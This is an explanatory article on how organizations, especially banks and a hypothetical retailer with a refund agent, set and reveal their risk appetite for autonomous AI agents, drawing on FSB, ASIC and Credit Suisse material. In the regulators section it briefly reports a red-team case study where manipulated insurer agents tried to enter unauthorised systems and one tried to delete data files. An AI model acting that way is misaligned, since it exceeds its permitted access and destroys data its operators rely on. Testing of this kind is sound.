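# Eliciting an organization's real risk appetite for autonomous AI agents

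## What is risk appetite, and why might an organization not know its own?

A retailer uses an AI system to handle refund requests. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the returns policy, and works out whether the customer is owed a refund. So far an employee has approved every payment. The retailer must now choose whether to keep that step or let the system pay on its own. Dropping the step would save staff time and pay customers with honest claims sooner. Some money would also go to people who aren't entitled to it, and nobody would notice those mistakes until afterwards, if at all.

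The choice depends on the retailer's risk appetite, which is the amount and types of risk an organization is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. Banks and their regulators use the term routinely, and it applies equally to a shop with a refund system. Any organization that lets software act on its behalf accepts some level of failure, even if nobody there has decided what that level is. An organization that hasn't decided may do so only after its first serious incident.

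### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools and takes some steps without a person's approval. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without that approval. The refund system already has a little autonomy, since it searches the order records without approval, and the retailer is considering whether to give it more.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set out definitions of risk terms in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). It wrote the definitions mainly for institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system, but they need little change for a retailer.

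Risk capacity is the most risk an organization could bear before breaching its financial, legal or operational constraints. For a bank, these include capital rules and obligations to depositors, but the Financial Stability Board also counts technical infrastructure, expertise and skill at managing risk. A retailer with plenty of cash therefore has less risk capacity than its bank balance suggests if nobody can trace why its refund agent paid a claim.

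Risk appetite is how much of its risk capacity the organization is willing to use, and on which types of risk. A risk limit is a measurable ceiling that allocates part of the appetite to a unit, an activity or a type of risk, such as a cap on what the agent may pay out in a day. The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the organization is running at one point in time, before and (where appropriate) after allowing for its safeguards. For the refund agent, the assessment before safeguards would cover all the wrong payments it is likely to make, and the one after safeguards would cover only those the retailer fails to stop or recover. The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be measurable partly because a firm without measurable limits can exceed its capacity without knowing it.

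"Tolerance" is used less consistently. According to a footnote to the same principles, authors give "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" slightly different meanings, and the Financial Stability Board avoids "risk tolerance". Decision analysts, who apply probability and utility theory to business choices, use "risk tolerance" to mean a sum of money that describes how averse to risk a decision maker is. In what follows, that sum is the risk-tolerance parameter, or R. "Risk appetite" is the general term for what an organization is willing to accept, and "tolerance" by itself refers to a level of failure.

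### What a firm says, what it does and what it should accept

An organization's stated tolerance is the level of failure it says it will accept, and its revealed tolerance is the level its decisions and conduct imply it accepts. Suppose the retailer's directors approve a policy that no agent may pay out money in error. In the weeks before Christmas the queue of refunds grows, a manager switches off the approval step, and nobody switches it back on in January. The stated tolerance is still zero, but the revealed tolerance is whatever rate of wrong payments the agent has produced since then. However, if nobody has counted the wrong payments, the retailer's conduct may reflect ignorance of the error rate rather than willingness to accept it.

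The two could also agree and both be wrong, because neither settles how much failure the organization ought to accept. One well-developed answer starts from the shareholders. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, asked what risk preference a company must have if it acts in their interests. He measures that preference with R, which is approximately the stake at which a decision maker would be indifferent between declining and accepting a bet with equal chances of winning R and losing half of R. The larger R is, the closer the decision maker comes to judging by expected value alone.

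A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company feels only that fraction of its gains and losses. If her own parameter is *r*, she would like the company to act with

R = *r* / *s*.

Someone with an *r* of $100,000 who holds one ten-thousandth of the shares would therefore want the company's R to be $1 billion. Shareholders will want different values of R, but Smith proved that the company's R must lie between the lowest and the highest of these. He assumed that the company can rank any two gambles, that its preferences change smoothly, and that it never goes against a choice that some shareholders favor and none oppose. Using published estimates of individuals' risk tolerance, he concluded that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should be far less risk averse than decision analysts usually advise.

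By that reasoning, a large listed retailer should compare the average cost of wrong refunds with the average saving and largely ignore how much the losses vary, at least when they are independent of other risks in the economy. A manager who insists on approving every small refund would be too cautious, even if doing so looks prudent.

But the result depends on whose losses count. Smith left customers and employees out of the company's objective because contracts and the law protect them, whereas the Financial Stability Board tells institutions to consider customers' interests when they set their appetite. If the refund agent refuses a valid claim, the customer loses money, but the shareholders may never notice unless she complains or shops elsewhere. Counting her loss could make an otherwise acceptable error rate unacceptable, and studying the retailer's past conduct would not settle whether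 to count it.

### Why nobody may know the answer

The people in a retailer don't all gain or lose from the same things. A head of customer service with a target for response times has reason to let the agent pay, while the finance director has to explain the losses. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the general problem: a person engaged to act on someone else's behalf will not always act in that person's best interests, and watching closely enough to prevent this costs money. (Economists call the person engaged an "agent" too.) The problem arises at every level of management, so no single level holds the firm's true preference. Smith cited studies from the 1960s which found that managers of the same company varied considerably in their attitudes to risk, so one unit may turn down an investment that another would gladly make.

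Boards do not necessarily resolve these differences, or even discuss them in those terms. For *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity* (2024), Bryce, Ashby and Ring interviewed 30 people from British boardrooms, most of them directors. The chief executive of a large housing organization doubted ever having heard anyone say "our risk appetite is X" in a meeting. Some interviewees thought it easy enough to set hard limits on financial risk, while others thought objective limits impossible for other kinds of risk. They also meant different things by risk. A retailer's risk director described the board's job as oversight and compliance, while the housing chief executive warned that taking no risk might be the biggest risk of all. The researchers found their interviewees partly through professional connections, so the study cannot show how common these views and experiences are.

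The agent's novelty makes an organization's risk appetite even harder to know. A lender can consult decades of defaults, but a retailer with a new refund agent has a few months of records at best. Those records may not include the most damaging failure, such as a fraudster finding wording that makes the agent pay every time. If the agent's developer then replaces the underlying model, some of the records describe a system the retailer no longer uses. Directors can hardly say how many failures of a given kind they would accept when they have never seen one and don't know how often to expect it.

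The people who write the policy are also far removed from the people who configure the agent. The Financial Stability Board prescribes that an institution's board of directors approve a written risk appetite statement, which the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn into targets and constraints for each line of business. An agent's permissions are set at a much lower level, more likely by an engineer or an operations manager who has a queue to clear and may not have read the statement. Even for banks, the Financial Stability Board did not assume that views at the top and lower down would match, so it asked institutions and their supervisors to compare them through employee surveys, independent reviews and internal reports.

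Some organizations may not know their risk appetite because they have not yet formed one. Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, blamed an impoverished idea of risk appetite for part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He urged boards, managers and regulators to see appetite as the outcome of a continuing process inside the organization that involves values as much as metrics. He called his alternative "risk appetizing", which the blog Eight to Late (2012) summarizes as people with different views of risk working towards an agreement on what the organization will bear. If he is right, the retailer's directors may form their appetite only by arguing about it after a consultant asks what it is. Their answer could still be useful, but it would be a decision, and a different group of people might have decided differently.

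### Can a firm have an appetite at all?

Jensen and Meckling would probably have doubted that a firm can have a risk appetite at all. They held that a firm is a legal fiction where contracts among individuals meet, and that it behaves like a market because its behavior results from balancing many people's conflicting aims. They considered it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be, because "the firm is not an individual". They described universities, charities and government bodies the same way, so their view covers nearly every organization that might use an AI agent. The word "appetite" adds to the problem by likening an organization to a living creature, and *A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique* criticizes it as a guiding metaphor for management.

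 That critique (2018) sorts the metaphor's flaws under the three headings in its title.

Decision analysts can accept nearly all of this and continue their work, because a policy on risk doesn't require a group mind. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) describes their position, in which a corporate risk preference is a rule or policy. Analysts draw it from the judgment of people inside the organization so that everyone can apply it consistently. They do not claim that it is the preference the company should have or the one its shareholders hold. Smith describes a version called the "subscription model", in which the firm declares its attitude to risk, perhaps in its charter, and people who choose to work for it or buy its shares agree to accept that attitude.

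The reply works, but it only gives a firm a reason to have some policy and does little to help it choose one. Bickel applied three published rules of thumb for R to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts. A quarter of the exploration budget gave $241 million, a sixth of the book value of its equity gave $18.5 billion, and a fifth of the market value gave $70.4 billion. With the first figure, the company would refuse an even chance of winning $1 billion or losing $500 million; with either of the others, it would accept. The comparison is a little unfair to the first rule, which its inventors meant for an exploration unit rather than a whole company. But the other two rules also gave very different figures, even though they came from close colleagues. They had roughly agreed in the 1970s only because the companies they were based on had market values below their book values.

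Bickel's own position is between the two camps. He accepted that corporations have no risk preferences of their own, but observed that a bad result often costs a firm more than the sum in the accounts, because lenders charge more, customers leave, and managers whose wealth is tied up in the company want compensation for the uncertainty. A firm that leaves these costs out of its calculations will look risk averse, and a corporate risk preference is then a shortcut for including them. He estimated that financial distress and expensive outside finance explained little of the caution that decision analysts had reported, and that managers' personal exposure explained somewhat more.

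The retailer could apply the same idea to its refund agent by having managers list what they fear from a wrong payment besides the lost money, such as complaints, repeat fraud or a letter from a regulator, and roughly estimate what each would cost. If they still hesitate to let the agent pay after including those costs, the remaining reluctance may come from the retailer's policy or from a manager who expects to be blamed.

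## What do banks put in a risk appetite statement?

Banks have had more practice than most firms at writing down their risk appetite, mainly because supervisors pressed them to after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments had rescued several large banks because a collapse would have hurt far more people than the banks' owners. A bank that expects a rescue has reason to take more risk, because its shareholders and lenders won't have to bear every loss. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) drew up a framework to reduce it, which G20 leaders endorsed, and closer supervision of the largest institutions was a key part.

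A supervisor can hardly judge whether a bank is taking more risk than it intended unless the bank has recorded how much it intended to take. In October 2011 the FSB noted that few institutions had a system for setting and tracking risk appetite that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. It reviewed the subject again in February 2013 and published its principles that November.

A bank writes its risk appetite statement partly for its supervisors, who have power over it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects the board to discuss the bank's risk appetite with supervisors, and the chief executive to set one that fits supervisors' expectations. Directors who would privately accept larger losses therefore have a reason not to write that down. A retailer that uses an AI agent to issue refunds has no supervisor reading its statement, so the statement could be franker, but nobody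 outside the firm will ask whether it is true.

### From the board's figure to a unit's limit

Top executives develop the statement with the board, and at some institutions the executives also approve it while the board only notes it. The FSB observed that boards which approve the statement tend to understand it better. Approving it may improve their understanding, but directors who already understand the subject may be the ones who insist on approving it. The FSB also suggested that supervisors read board minutes for signs that directors had rubber-stamped management's proposal.

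A bank's risk appetite statement gives figures for losses or other bad outcomes relative to something like earnings or capital, which the bank can divide among its units and add up again. It explains in words why the bank takes some risks and avoids others. The FSB also wants it to include the main assumptions behind the bank's plans, so that a later reader can tell when one of them no longer holds.

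An invented bank expects to earn $1.2 billion before tax this year. Its systems sometimes send a payment twice, or to the wrong account. The board will accept up to $12 million in net losses from these errors in any twelve months, or 1% of expected earnings. It explains that checking every payment by hand would delay wages and house purchases. It also states that it will not accept an error that leaves a customer without money overnight.

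The executives then divide the $12 million into risk limits for the business lines. The FSB wants limits to be specific, regularly monitored, and few enough that monitoring them is worth the cost. It also warns against basing them strictly on what other banks do or defaulting to the regulatory limit. The invented bank gives $11 million to its three business lines and holds back $1 million. Like many real banks, it sets two levels for each line: amber, which requires an explanation, and red, which requires action. The FSB does not use these colors in its principles and only asks managers to act in good time on exposures that approach or exceed a limit.

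| Business line | Losses in an ordinary year | Amber (80% of limit) | Red (the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Corporate | $2.5 million | $3.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Cards | $1.5 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Whole bank | $7.0 million | $9.6 million | $12.0 million |

Suppose retail losses over the past twelve months reach $4.1 million. The head of retail has to explain the rise to the chief risk officer and propose a remedy. At $5 million, retail stops sending large batches of payments until the chief risk officer agrees it can resume. Under the FSB's principles, the chief risk officer must also promptly tell the chief executive and the board about any material breach that could push the whole bank past its risk appetite. The chief executive needs a policy written beforehand on which breaches are serious enough to report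 to the supervisor.

The head of retail might ask for a higher limit instead. The FSB allows this as long as the bank as a whole stays within its appetite, for instance because another business line isn't using its full limit. Retail could take the $1 million in reserve or some of the corporate line's unused limit. It would be worth recording these requests, because a limit doesn't constrain a unit if it rises whenever the unit reaches it.

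The stress test identifies events that could push the bank outside its appetite. For example, a faulty software release might duplicate 30,000 retail payments averaging $1,000 each. If the bank recovers 80% of the money, it loses $6 million. That brings retail's losses for the year to $9 million, well over its limit, and the whole bank's to $13 million, over the $12 million the board approved. The bank would survive easily, since its risk capacity is far larger, but the directors now know that one bad release in an otherwise ordinary year would push losses above the level they said they would accept. They can pay for software that holds back suspicious batches, or they can raise the approved figure and admit that they tolerate such a release. They would learn more about their real appetite from making that choice than from setting the original figure.

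The procedure gives no basis for the $12 million figure. The FSB says that setting and allocating the appetite "entails judgement" and needs contributions from lower levels of the organization as well as the top, but it gives no method for eliciting that judgment from directors. A board could approve a round number like one percent of earnings without considering even one wrong payment.

### Why agent failures are hard to put in numbers

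The failures an organization should expect from an AI agent are more like a bank's operational risks than its lending or trading risks. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Conduct risk is the risk that a firm's behavior harms its customers or the markets it trades in. The FSB's June 2026 consultation document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists unauthorized actions, mistaken actions, leaks of sensitive data and disruption of connected systems among the dangers of agents. Most of these would count as operational failures if an employee caused them. A refund agent that rejects valid claims would also be a conduct problem.

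Credit risk is easier to measure because a loan comes with most of the necessary quantities. The usual formula is

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount lent.

A bank with 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, a 2% default rate and a 40% loss on each default should expect to lose 0.02 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $800,000. It can estimate both rates from thousands of similar loans, and it can reduce the risk by lending less. For market risk, the bank can use daily prices to revalue a trader's positions every evening.

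Wrong payments have no equivalent of the amount lent. A software fault can affect one payment or all of them, and the worst events are rare, so the average of ordinary years is a poor guide to them. Even a record with no serious errors is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that made serious errors in 3 of every 1,000 payments would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 payments without one. At a million payments a year, the same rate would mean 3,000 serious errors. The one-in-twenty figure assumes that errors are independent, which is false if one fault or one fraudster's trick affects thousands of payments at once.

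Errors can also be harder to detect than defaults. A bank notices when a borrower stops paying, but a customer who receives too much money may not report it. Low recorded losses can therefore mean that a unit makes few errors or that it finds few of them. A manager close to the amber level has a reason not to look harder, since better detection raises recorded losses before it makes the bank safer.

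Measuring conduct failures by the bank's own losses misses much of the harm, because customers bear it. The Financial Stability Board still asked banks to cover such risks, using written boundaries or indicators where numbers are unavailable, and to make even these limits measurable through qualitative assessment. A bank might track complaints, near misses or overdue audit findings, but these are only proxies. For example, complaints about refunds can fall because an AI agent treats customers better, or because the same agent now handles complaints and customers give up. These difficulties are consistent with the doubts some of Bryce and colleagues' interviewees had about objective limits outside finance.

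An organization can still set a limit on agent failures under these conditions, but the figure will depend heavily on assumptions about errors that nobody has seen. A board's approval of the limit means very little unless it also covers those assumptions.

### Does writing it down help?

Power published *The risk management of nothing* four years before the FSB's principles, but parts of his criticism apply to them. He argued that firm-wide risk management had come to follow the logic of an audit trail. Firms produced evidence that they had followed a process, but the process dealt badly with how institutions depend on one another. In his view, the comfort it gave was justified only in some circumstances and might be an illusion.

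The invented payments line would satisfy an auditor, since it has an approved figure, an owner for each limit and a regular report. It could still miss an event that matters, such as a fault at a software supplier that stops payments at this bank and its competitors on the same morning. The FSB partly addressed this in 2013 by asking banks to consider how risks in different business lines compound one another and to include outside suppliers in their frameworks. But each bank still draws up its own framework without being able to see the whole system.

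Marshall and co-authors' 2018 critique of the appetite metaphor takes its three headings from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1991 classification of the standard arguments against reform. The payments line can illustrate each one. Futility means the reform changes nothing, so the bank would send just as many wrong payments without a limit. Perversity means the reform makes the problem worse. Retail managers with $3 million of losses and a $5 million limit might treat the remaining $2 million as an allowance and stop paying for checks. Jeopardy means the reform endangers something already achieved. Staff who used to report every near miss might stop if their reports counted against their unit.

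Hirschman was wary of such arguments because opponents of reform use them so readily, and a bank need not accept them without evidence. It could compare error rates and near-miss reports from before and after it introduced a limit. The perversity argument seems the most worrying for AI agents, because an agent's operator can use up an allowance by removing an approval step, which also reduces people's workload.

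The best defense of these statements is that they can be useful even if the figure is wrong. The FSB described the statement as a tool for promoting debate, which gives the board, risk managers and internal auditors a basis for challenging what management wants to do. At the invented bank, a risk manager who wants to delay a software release can point to a figure that the directors approved and a stress test that exceeds it. Without them, she has only her own unease to set against a sales target. Even Power might accept much of this, because people can revise a figure more easily once they have one to argue about.

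The defense holds only where the debate takes place. The FSB suggested that supervisors ask boards how their risk appetite had affected the institution's decisions, and a retailer's directors could ask themselves the same question. If the statement has never delayed a launch, changed a budget or restored an approval step, it probably hasn't structured much debate either. The FSB also wanted compensation to be consistent with risk appetite. A manager whose bonus depends on the speed of refunds has an incentive that conflicts with the statement.

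### What financial regulators expect for AI agents

Regulators have begun to apply risk appetite frameworks to AI. In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB proposed that boards consider AI risks when they set and review their risk appetite. The factors to consider include how much autonomy a system has, how it could affect customers and how far it depends on outside suppliers. The FSB also used the term "risk tolerance", which it had avoided in 2013, and defined it as the boundaries of specific risks that an institution can take or withstand.

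A board could express part of its appetite by naming prohibited uses, such as the FSB's example of fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. A prohibition is the easiest kind of appetite to write because it needs no estimate of error rates. A board can also easily approve one without thinking much about its drawbacks, and the unit that bears them may then look for exceptions.

The FSB suggested that institutions define which actions agents are forbidden to take and which need a person's approval. For example, payments above a certain value might need approval from one person or authorization from two. It also proposed that institutions investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and decide in advance which performance figures should trigger a change in the form of oversight. These measures respond to a weakness in the 2013 procedure, which relies on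 people noticing that an exposure is approaching its limit. The FSB now considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. An agent could drift outside the institution's risk appetite before any employee knew. For instance, it could make a year's worth of wrong payments in an afternoon, before the next monthly report showed them.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, published in its final version on October 15, 2026, lists twelve voluntary practices that institutions can adapt to their size and exposure. The first is to align the use of AI with business strategy and risk appetite. In one case study, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

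*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the FSB strengthened its passages on agents after the consultation. The FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that institutions adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warned that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change matters for how a firm chooses its limits. A bank may let a junior clerk approve refunds of up to $500 because it knows roughly what mistakes clerks make and how often. It does not know this about an agent, so the clerk's limit is a weak guide to the agent's, even if the two make equally few mistakes in an ordinary week.

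The FSB left each institution to decide where to set its triggers. Regulators with direct authority over banks have been no more specific about the level, although they differ in how firmly they press banks to set one. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry the following April. It expects boards to oversee an AI strategy consistent with the firm's risk appetite and tolerance settings. It also wants clearly defined triggers that let the firm act in time when a system does not work as expected, and said it would consider enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

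APRA found that these firms fell some way short of that. Many boards were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI, and APRA saw too much reliance on vendors' presentations. Few firms had put their AI governance into practice. Staff were using AI tools outside approved controls, and APRA wrote that the calibration of staff experiments to risk appetite "appears weak". Firms often relied on policies or after-the-fact checks where APRA would have preferred technical restrictions that prevented the behavior. Such a firm may have a sound risk appetite statement while its employees take a different level of risk every day. APRA studied a selected group and published no counts, so its letter does not show how common each weakness is. But these were among the largest firms it supervises, and smaller ones are unlikely to be much further ahead.

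American regulators have so far left AI agents out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase that American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quoted from the bulletin of one of the other agencies. Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

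The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to agents despite the exclusion, and that the guidance recommends using a bank's broader practices to decide which controls an excluded tool needs. The agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* still described that request as planned. An American bank that wants to let an agent send payments must therefore work out for itself how many wrong payments it would accept.

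## Do firms stay within the appetite they state?

A firm with written limits can check its records to see whether it keeps to them, but outsiders rarely see those records. Seven of Australia's largest financial firms had to show theirs to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces directors' legal duties. In August 2018, after a public inquiry had exposed misconduct across Australian banking, pensions and insurance, the government funded ASIC to examine how the boards of large companies worked in practice.

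ASIC used legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents for its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019), including papers and minutes from board and risk committee meetings. Its staff also held 60 interviews with directors and executives. The report covered Australia's four biggest banks, the insurer IAG, and AMP and IOOF, which mainly manage savings and pensions. ASIC named the firms but did not reveal which firm had done what.

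### Two years outside the limits

All seven firms had a board-approved risk appetite statement. ASIC compared how well they kept to it for financial risks, such as credit, and for non-financial risks (operational, conduct and compliance). It concentrated on compliance risk, which is the risk of penalties or losses from breaking laws, rules or codes.

It published figures for two firms. One firm tracked three financial risks and three non-financial ones through 2017 and 2018. The financial risks stayed within appetite for all 24 months. Two of the non-financial risks were outside appetite for all 24, and the third was close to its limit throughout. At the other firm, in September 2018, 62% of the metrics for non-financial risk were outside appetite or approaching it, compared with 6% of the metrics for financial risk. One of its non-financial risks stayed outside appetite for 30 consecutive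 months, and another moved in and out over 30 months.

The 62% includes metrics that were approaching a limit but hadn't breached it. The share outside their limits was smaller, though still at least a fifth. ASIC wrote that being outside appetite was "the norm – not the exception" at several of the firms, but it did not give a number, and it may have picked its two examples because they were striking.

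A breach rate also depends on where the board set the limit, so a firm with strict limits and a firm with careless managers could both report 62%. One of the seven had set no compliance risk appetite at the parent-company level, so it could not breach one at that level.

The firms were also all in one sector of one country, and ASIC examined them just after a scandal. The law firm Mallesons thought ASIC should have included companies from the rest of the economy, and criticized it for looking only at compliance. Those years may have been unusually bad, or the scandal may have made managers more honest about breaches they would once have played down. The figures are therefore no basis for estimating how often a retailer, or a bank in another country, exceeds its appetite. They do show that a large, closely regulated firm with an approved statement and a risk committee can spend two years outside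 its own limits.

### Did the boards accept it?

ASIC thought the long breaches suggested "tacit acceptance" by the boards. It proposed that directors ask themselves whether they expect the company to operate within its stated appetite in the ordinary course of business, and whether they require managers to do everything in their power to bring it back, or else stop the activity responsible, when it falls outside. A board that answers no to either question will probably look as if it has accepted a higher appetite than the one it wrote down. Shipton (2019), then ASIC's chair, told directors in his speech *Launch of ASIC’s report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk* that managers had been outside appetite for months or years "without any serious attempt by boards to rein them in".

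Some of the minutes support his claim. At one board meeting, managers asked three times for retroactive approval of something that had needed prior approval. The directors "expressed concern" each time and then approved it. A manager there could reasonably conclude that prior approval was optional.

However, minutes are weak evidence of what boards failed to do. ASIC found signs of active oversight in only 29% of the items that risk committees had to decide in 2018, but it described the minutes as brief and formulaic. Six of the firms held closed sessions without most managers present. Two of those six kept no minutes of these sessions, and two more kept only partial ones. A committee could have challenged a manager's plan at length without any record of it. How long the breaches lasted is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the minutes recorded.

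ASIC was also troubled by the wording of some statements, which declared that the firm complied with all laws or required full regulatory compliance. A firm that knows it has never achieved this can confuse or mislead its staff and regulators by writing it down. Managers also can't tell from a limit of zero when to stop and call for help, because three minor breaches exceed it just as three hundred serious ones do.

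But boards have a reason for writing such sentences. A company can choose how much credit risk to take, but not whether to obey the law. Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026) made this point in *Inquiry into ASX Group* about ASX, which operates Australia's main stock exchange and had treated compliance as a risk to manage to a chosen level. A director who wrote "we accept forty breaches a year" would be honest, but the statement might well hurt them in court.

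A board can avoid this problem by stating the duty separately from its response to a breach. ASIC liked statements that also described what the company would do when it broke a rule, including how staff should identify, report and fix the breach. A retailer could state that its refund agent must never reject a valid claim, and add that ten such rejections in a week will bring back human review. That threshold is much closer to the retailer's real tolerance than the stated duty is.

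### What else a long breach can mean

Suppose the retail line of the invented bank has exceeded its $5 million limit on wrong payments for eighteen months. The monthly report would look the same under any of three explanations. The directors may be willing to lose more than they said. They may want to get back under the limit but have no quick way to do it. Or the metric may be bad, and the people who understand payments may now ignore it.

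ASIC found that several firms blamed a shortage of people with the right expertise for taking so long to bring risk back within appetite. At one firm, the chief risk officer doubted the accuracy of a compliance metric and expected the firm to drop it, while the director who chaired the risk committee defended it and knew of no plan to do so. At two firms, some directors couldn't explain the compliance risk metrics or understood them inconsistently. It is hard to say that those directors accepted a level of risk, even tacitly.

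Finding out which explanation fits requires looking at what the bank did during the eighteen months, starting with its budget. If the directors turned down a $400,000 repair that would probably have worked, and the bank then lost $2 million more than its limit, they were evidently willing to run that risk. Spending on advice is less informative. ASX has been the subject of more than 120 outside reports since January 2020, and Whitfield and colleagues concluded that the cycle of reviews had overwhelmed the company.

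Missed deadlines are also evidence of the bank's real risk appetite, though software projects slip even when everyone cares about them. A repair that slips from June to December, and then to the following June, is stronger evidence if nobody had to justify the new date. It also matters whether the bank did anything to limit the risk in the meantime, such as having temporary staff check large batches by hand.

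Complaints that a metric is flawed are more credible if they began before the breach than if they began with it. A replacement metric is also more credible if it raises the reported risk, since the change makes nobody's job easier.

The strongest evidence is whether the bank stopped or cut back the activity. ASIC argued that a firm without the expertise to fix a problem must consider changing its operations, and one of the seven firms said it would change how it provided certain products if it expected a lengthy breach. This weakens the excuse that repairs take time, because a bank that can't fix its payment software this year can still send fewer large batches. If it decides not to, it has chosen to accept the extra losses rather than lose business.

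Sometimes a firm stays outside its stated tolerance because the alternative is worse. One ASX system settles more than $80 billion of transactions on an average day, and switching it off to get back within tolerance would harm the whole Australian debt market. A long breach therefore indicates which of the available options the firm preferred, but it is a good guide to the firm's tolerance only if the firm had another option it could reasonably have taken.

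More than one explanation applied at ASX. ASIC appointed Whitfield and colleagues as an expert panel, and they conducted over 140 interviews and considered more than 10,000 documents. They found that risks had stayed outside tolerance for extended periods with little accountability for fixing them, and that the indicators were too poorly designed to guide decisions. Skilled people were scarce in places, but ASX had long spent a smaller share of its revenue on employees than comparable exchanges did. Its policy was also to pay out 80–90% of its underlying profit as dividends, so it would be hard to believe that it couldn't afford repairs. After the panel's interim report, ASX lowered the range to 75–85% and agreed to build up an extra $150 million of capital.

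### A bank that exceeded its financial limits

Credit Suisse did not keep to its limits on financial risk, although ASIC's comparison gives the impression that banks do. In March 2021 the Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of a former hedge fund manager, defaulted. A committee of four directors hired a law firm to investigate, and the investigators conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other data for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

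The bank financed Archegos's bets on share prices and held collateral, known as margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. The bank's credit risk managers had set two limits. One was $20 million of potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose from a default in all but the worst 5% of cases. The other was a $250 million loss in a simulated market crash.

Potential exposure reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million in August. The simulated loss reached $828 million in July. By then it was above its limit, and it stayed there virtually every week until the default. At the end of August, the trading business's risk unit asked to judge Archegos by a milder scenario, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The credit risk managers agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit. A committee of senior executives discussed the client in September,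 set no deadline, and didn't discuss it again for almost six months.

Early in 2021 the credit risk managers downgraded Archegos's credit rating and more than doubled its potential exposure limit, to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed a client with that rating no more than $10 million. The managers also doubled the limit on the simulated loss, to $500 million.

Credit Suisse's contracts allowed it to end the largest group of positions on any day and to demand more margin at three days' notice. Managers were afraid of losing the client, so they didn't use these rights. When the credit risk managers suggested asking the client for another $1 billion, the trading side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

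Bad measurement is also a small part of the explanation. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020. The figures for many clients jumped, some of the jumps turned out to be errors, and staff got used to discounting large numbers. But the crash scenario also showed high risk, and staff responded by making the scenario less severe. They were also wrong to think the figures for Archegos were too high, because they were too low. Three weeks before the default, the bank calculated the client's potential exposure as close to zero, which briefly put it within its limit. The eventual loss was more than ten times the alarming figure from August.

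So the real appetite was well above the written one, at least among the people who dealt with Archegos. It is less clear whether the bank as a whole shared it. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos two days before the default. Both had a strong incentive to remember it that way, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone on the committee had passed the warnings up. The investigators also left open whether the trading business had ignored the risks or failed to understand them.

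Other Credit Suisse clients besides Archegos were also over their limits. In October 2020, the bank's internal auditors reported 1,004 open excesses over credit limits. Market movements had caused 824 of them, which had been open for 100 days on average. The other 180 came from new trading or changes in collateral and had been open for 47 days on average. JPMorgan, like Credit Suisse, responded to breaches by changing the measure. Its London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank altered how it calculated the risk, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

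This doesn't contradict ASIC's 6%, because the two figures come from different levels of a firm. ASIC looked at metrics in board-approved statements, whereas Credit Suisse's auditors counted limits much further down. A bank could keep every metric in the board's statement within appetite and still have a thousand excesses at lower levels. Financial risks are easier to measure, as Shipton conceded, and one of ASIC's firms had 88 metrics for them and 14 for all other risks. That probably explains some of the contrast between the two kinds of risk, but the comparison is too narrow to show that banks generally respect financial limits.

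After the default, Credit Suisse took action against 23 people, dismissing nine of them, and set strict time limits for fixing breaches. It was also introducing a rule that large breaches of potential exposure limits lasting more than five days would go to the bank's top executives and then to the board's risk committee. The same procedure covered temporary increases in a limit, which makes it harder to resolve a breach by raising the limit. Such a rule would also have made the bank's tolerance for risk easier to see, because a named executive's decision to fix a breach or let it continue would have been recorded.

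### Breaches by an AI agent

A firm that uses an AI agent can often fix a breach faster than a bank can fix a compliance problem. If a retailer's refund agent exceeds its limit on wrong payments, a manager can restore the approval step the same afternoon, so the retailer can't easily argue, as a bank might, that it needed a year to find the right experts. A month-long breach is therefore better evidence of the retailer's real tolerance than a much longer compliance breach is of a bank's, provided that somebody was counting the wrong payments and believed the count.

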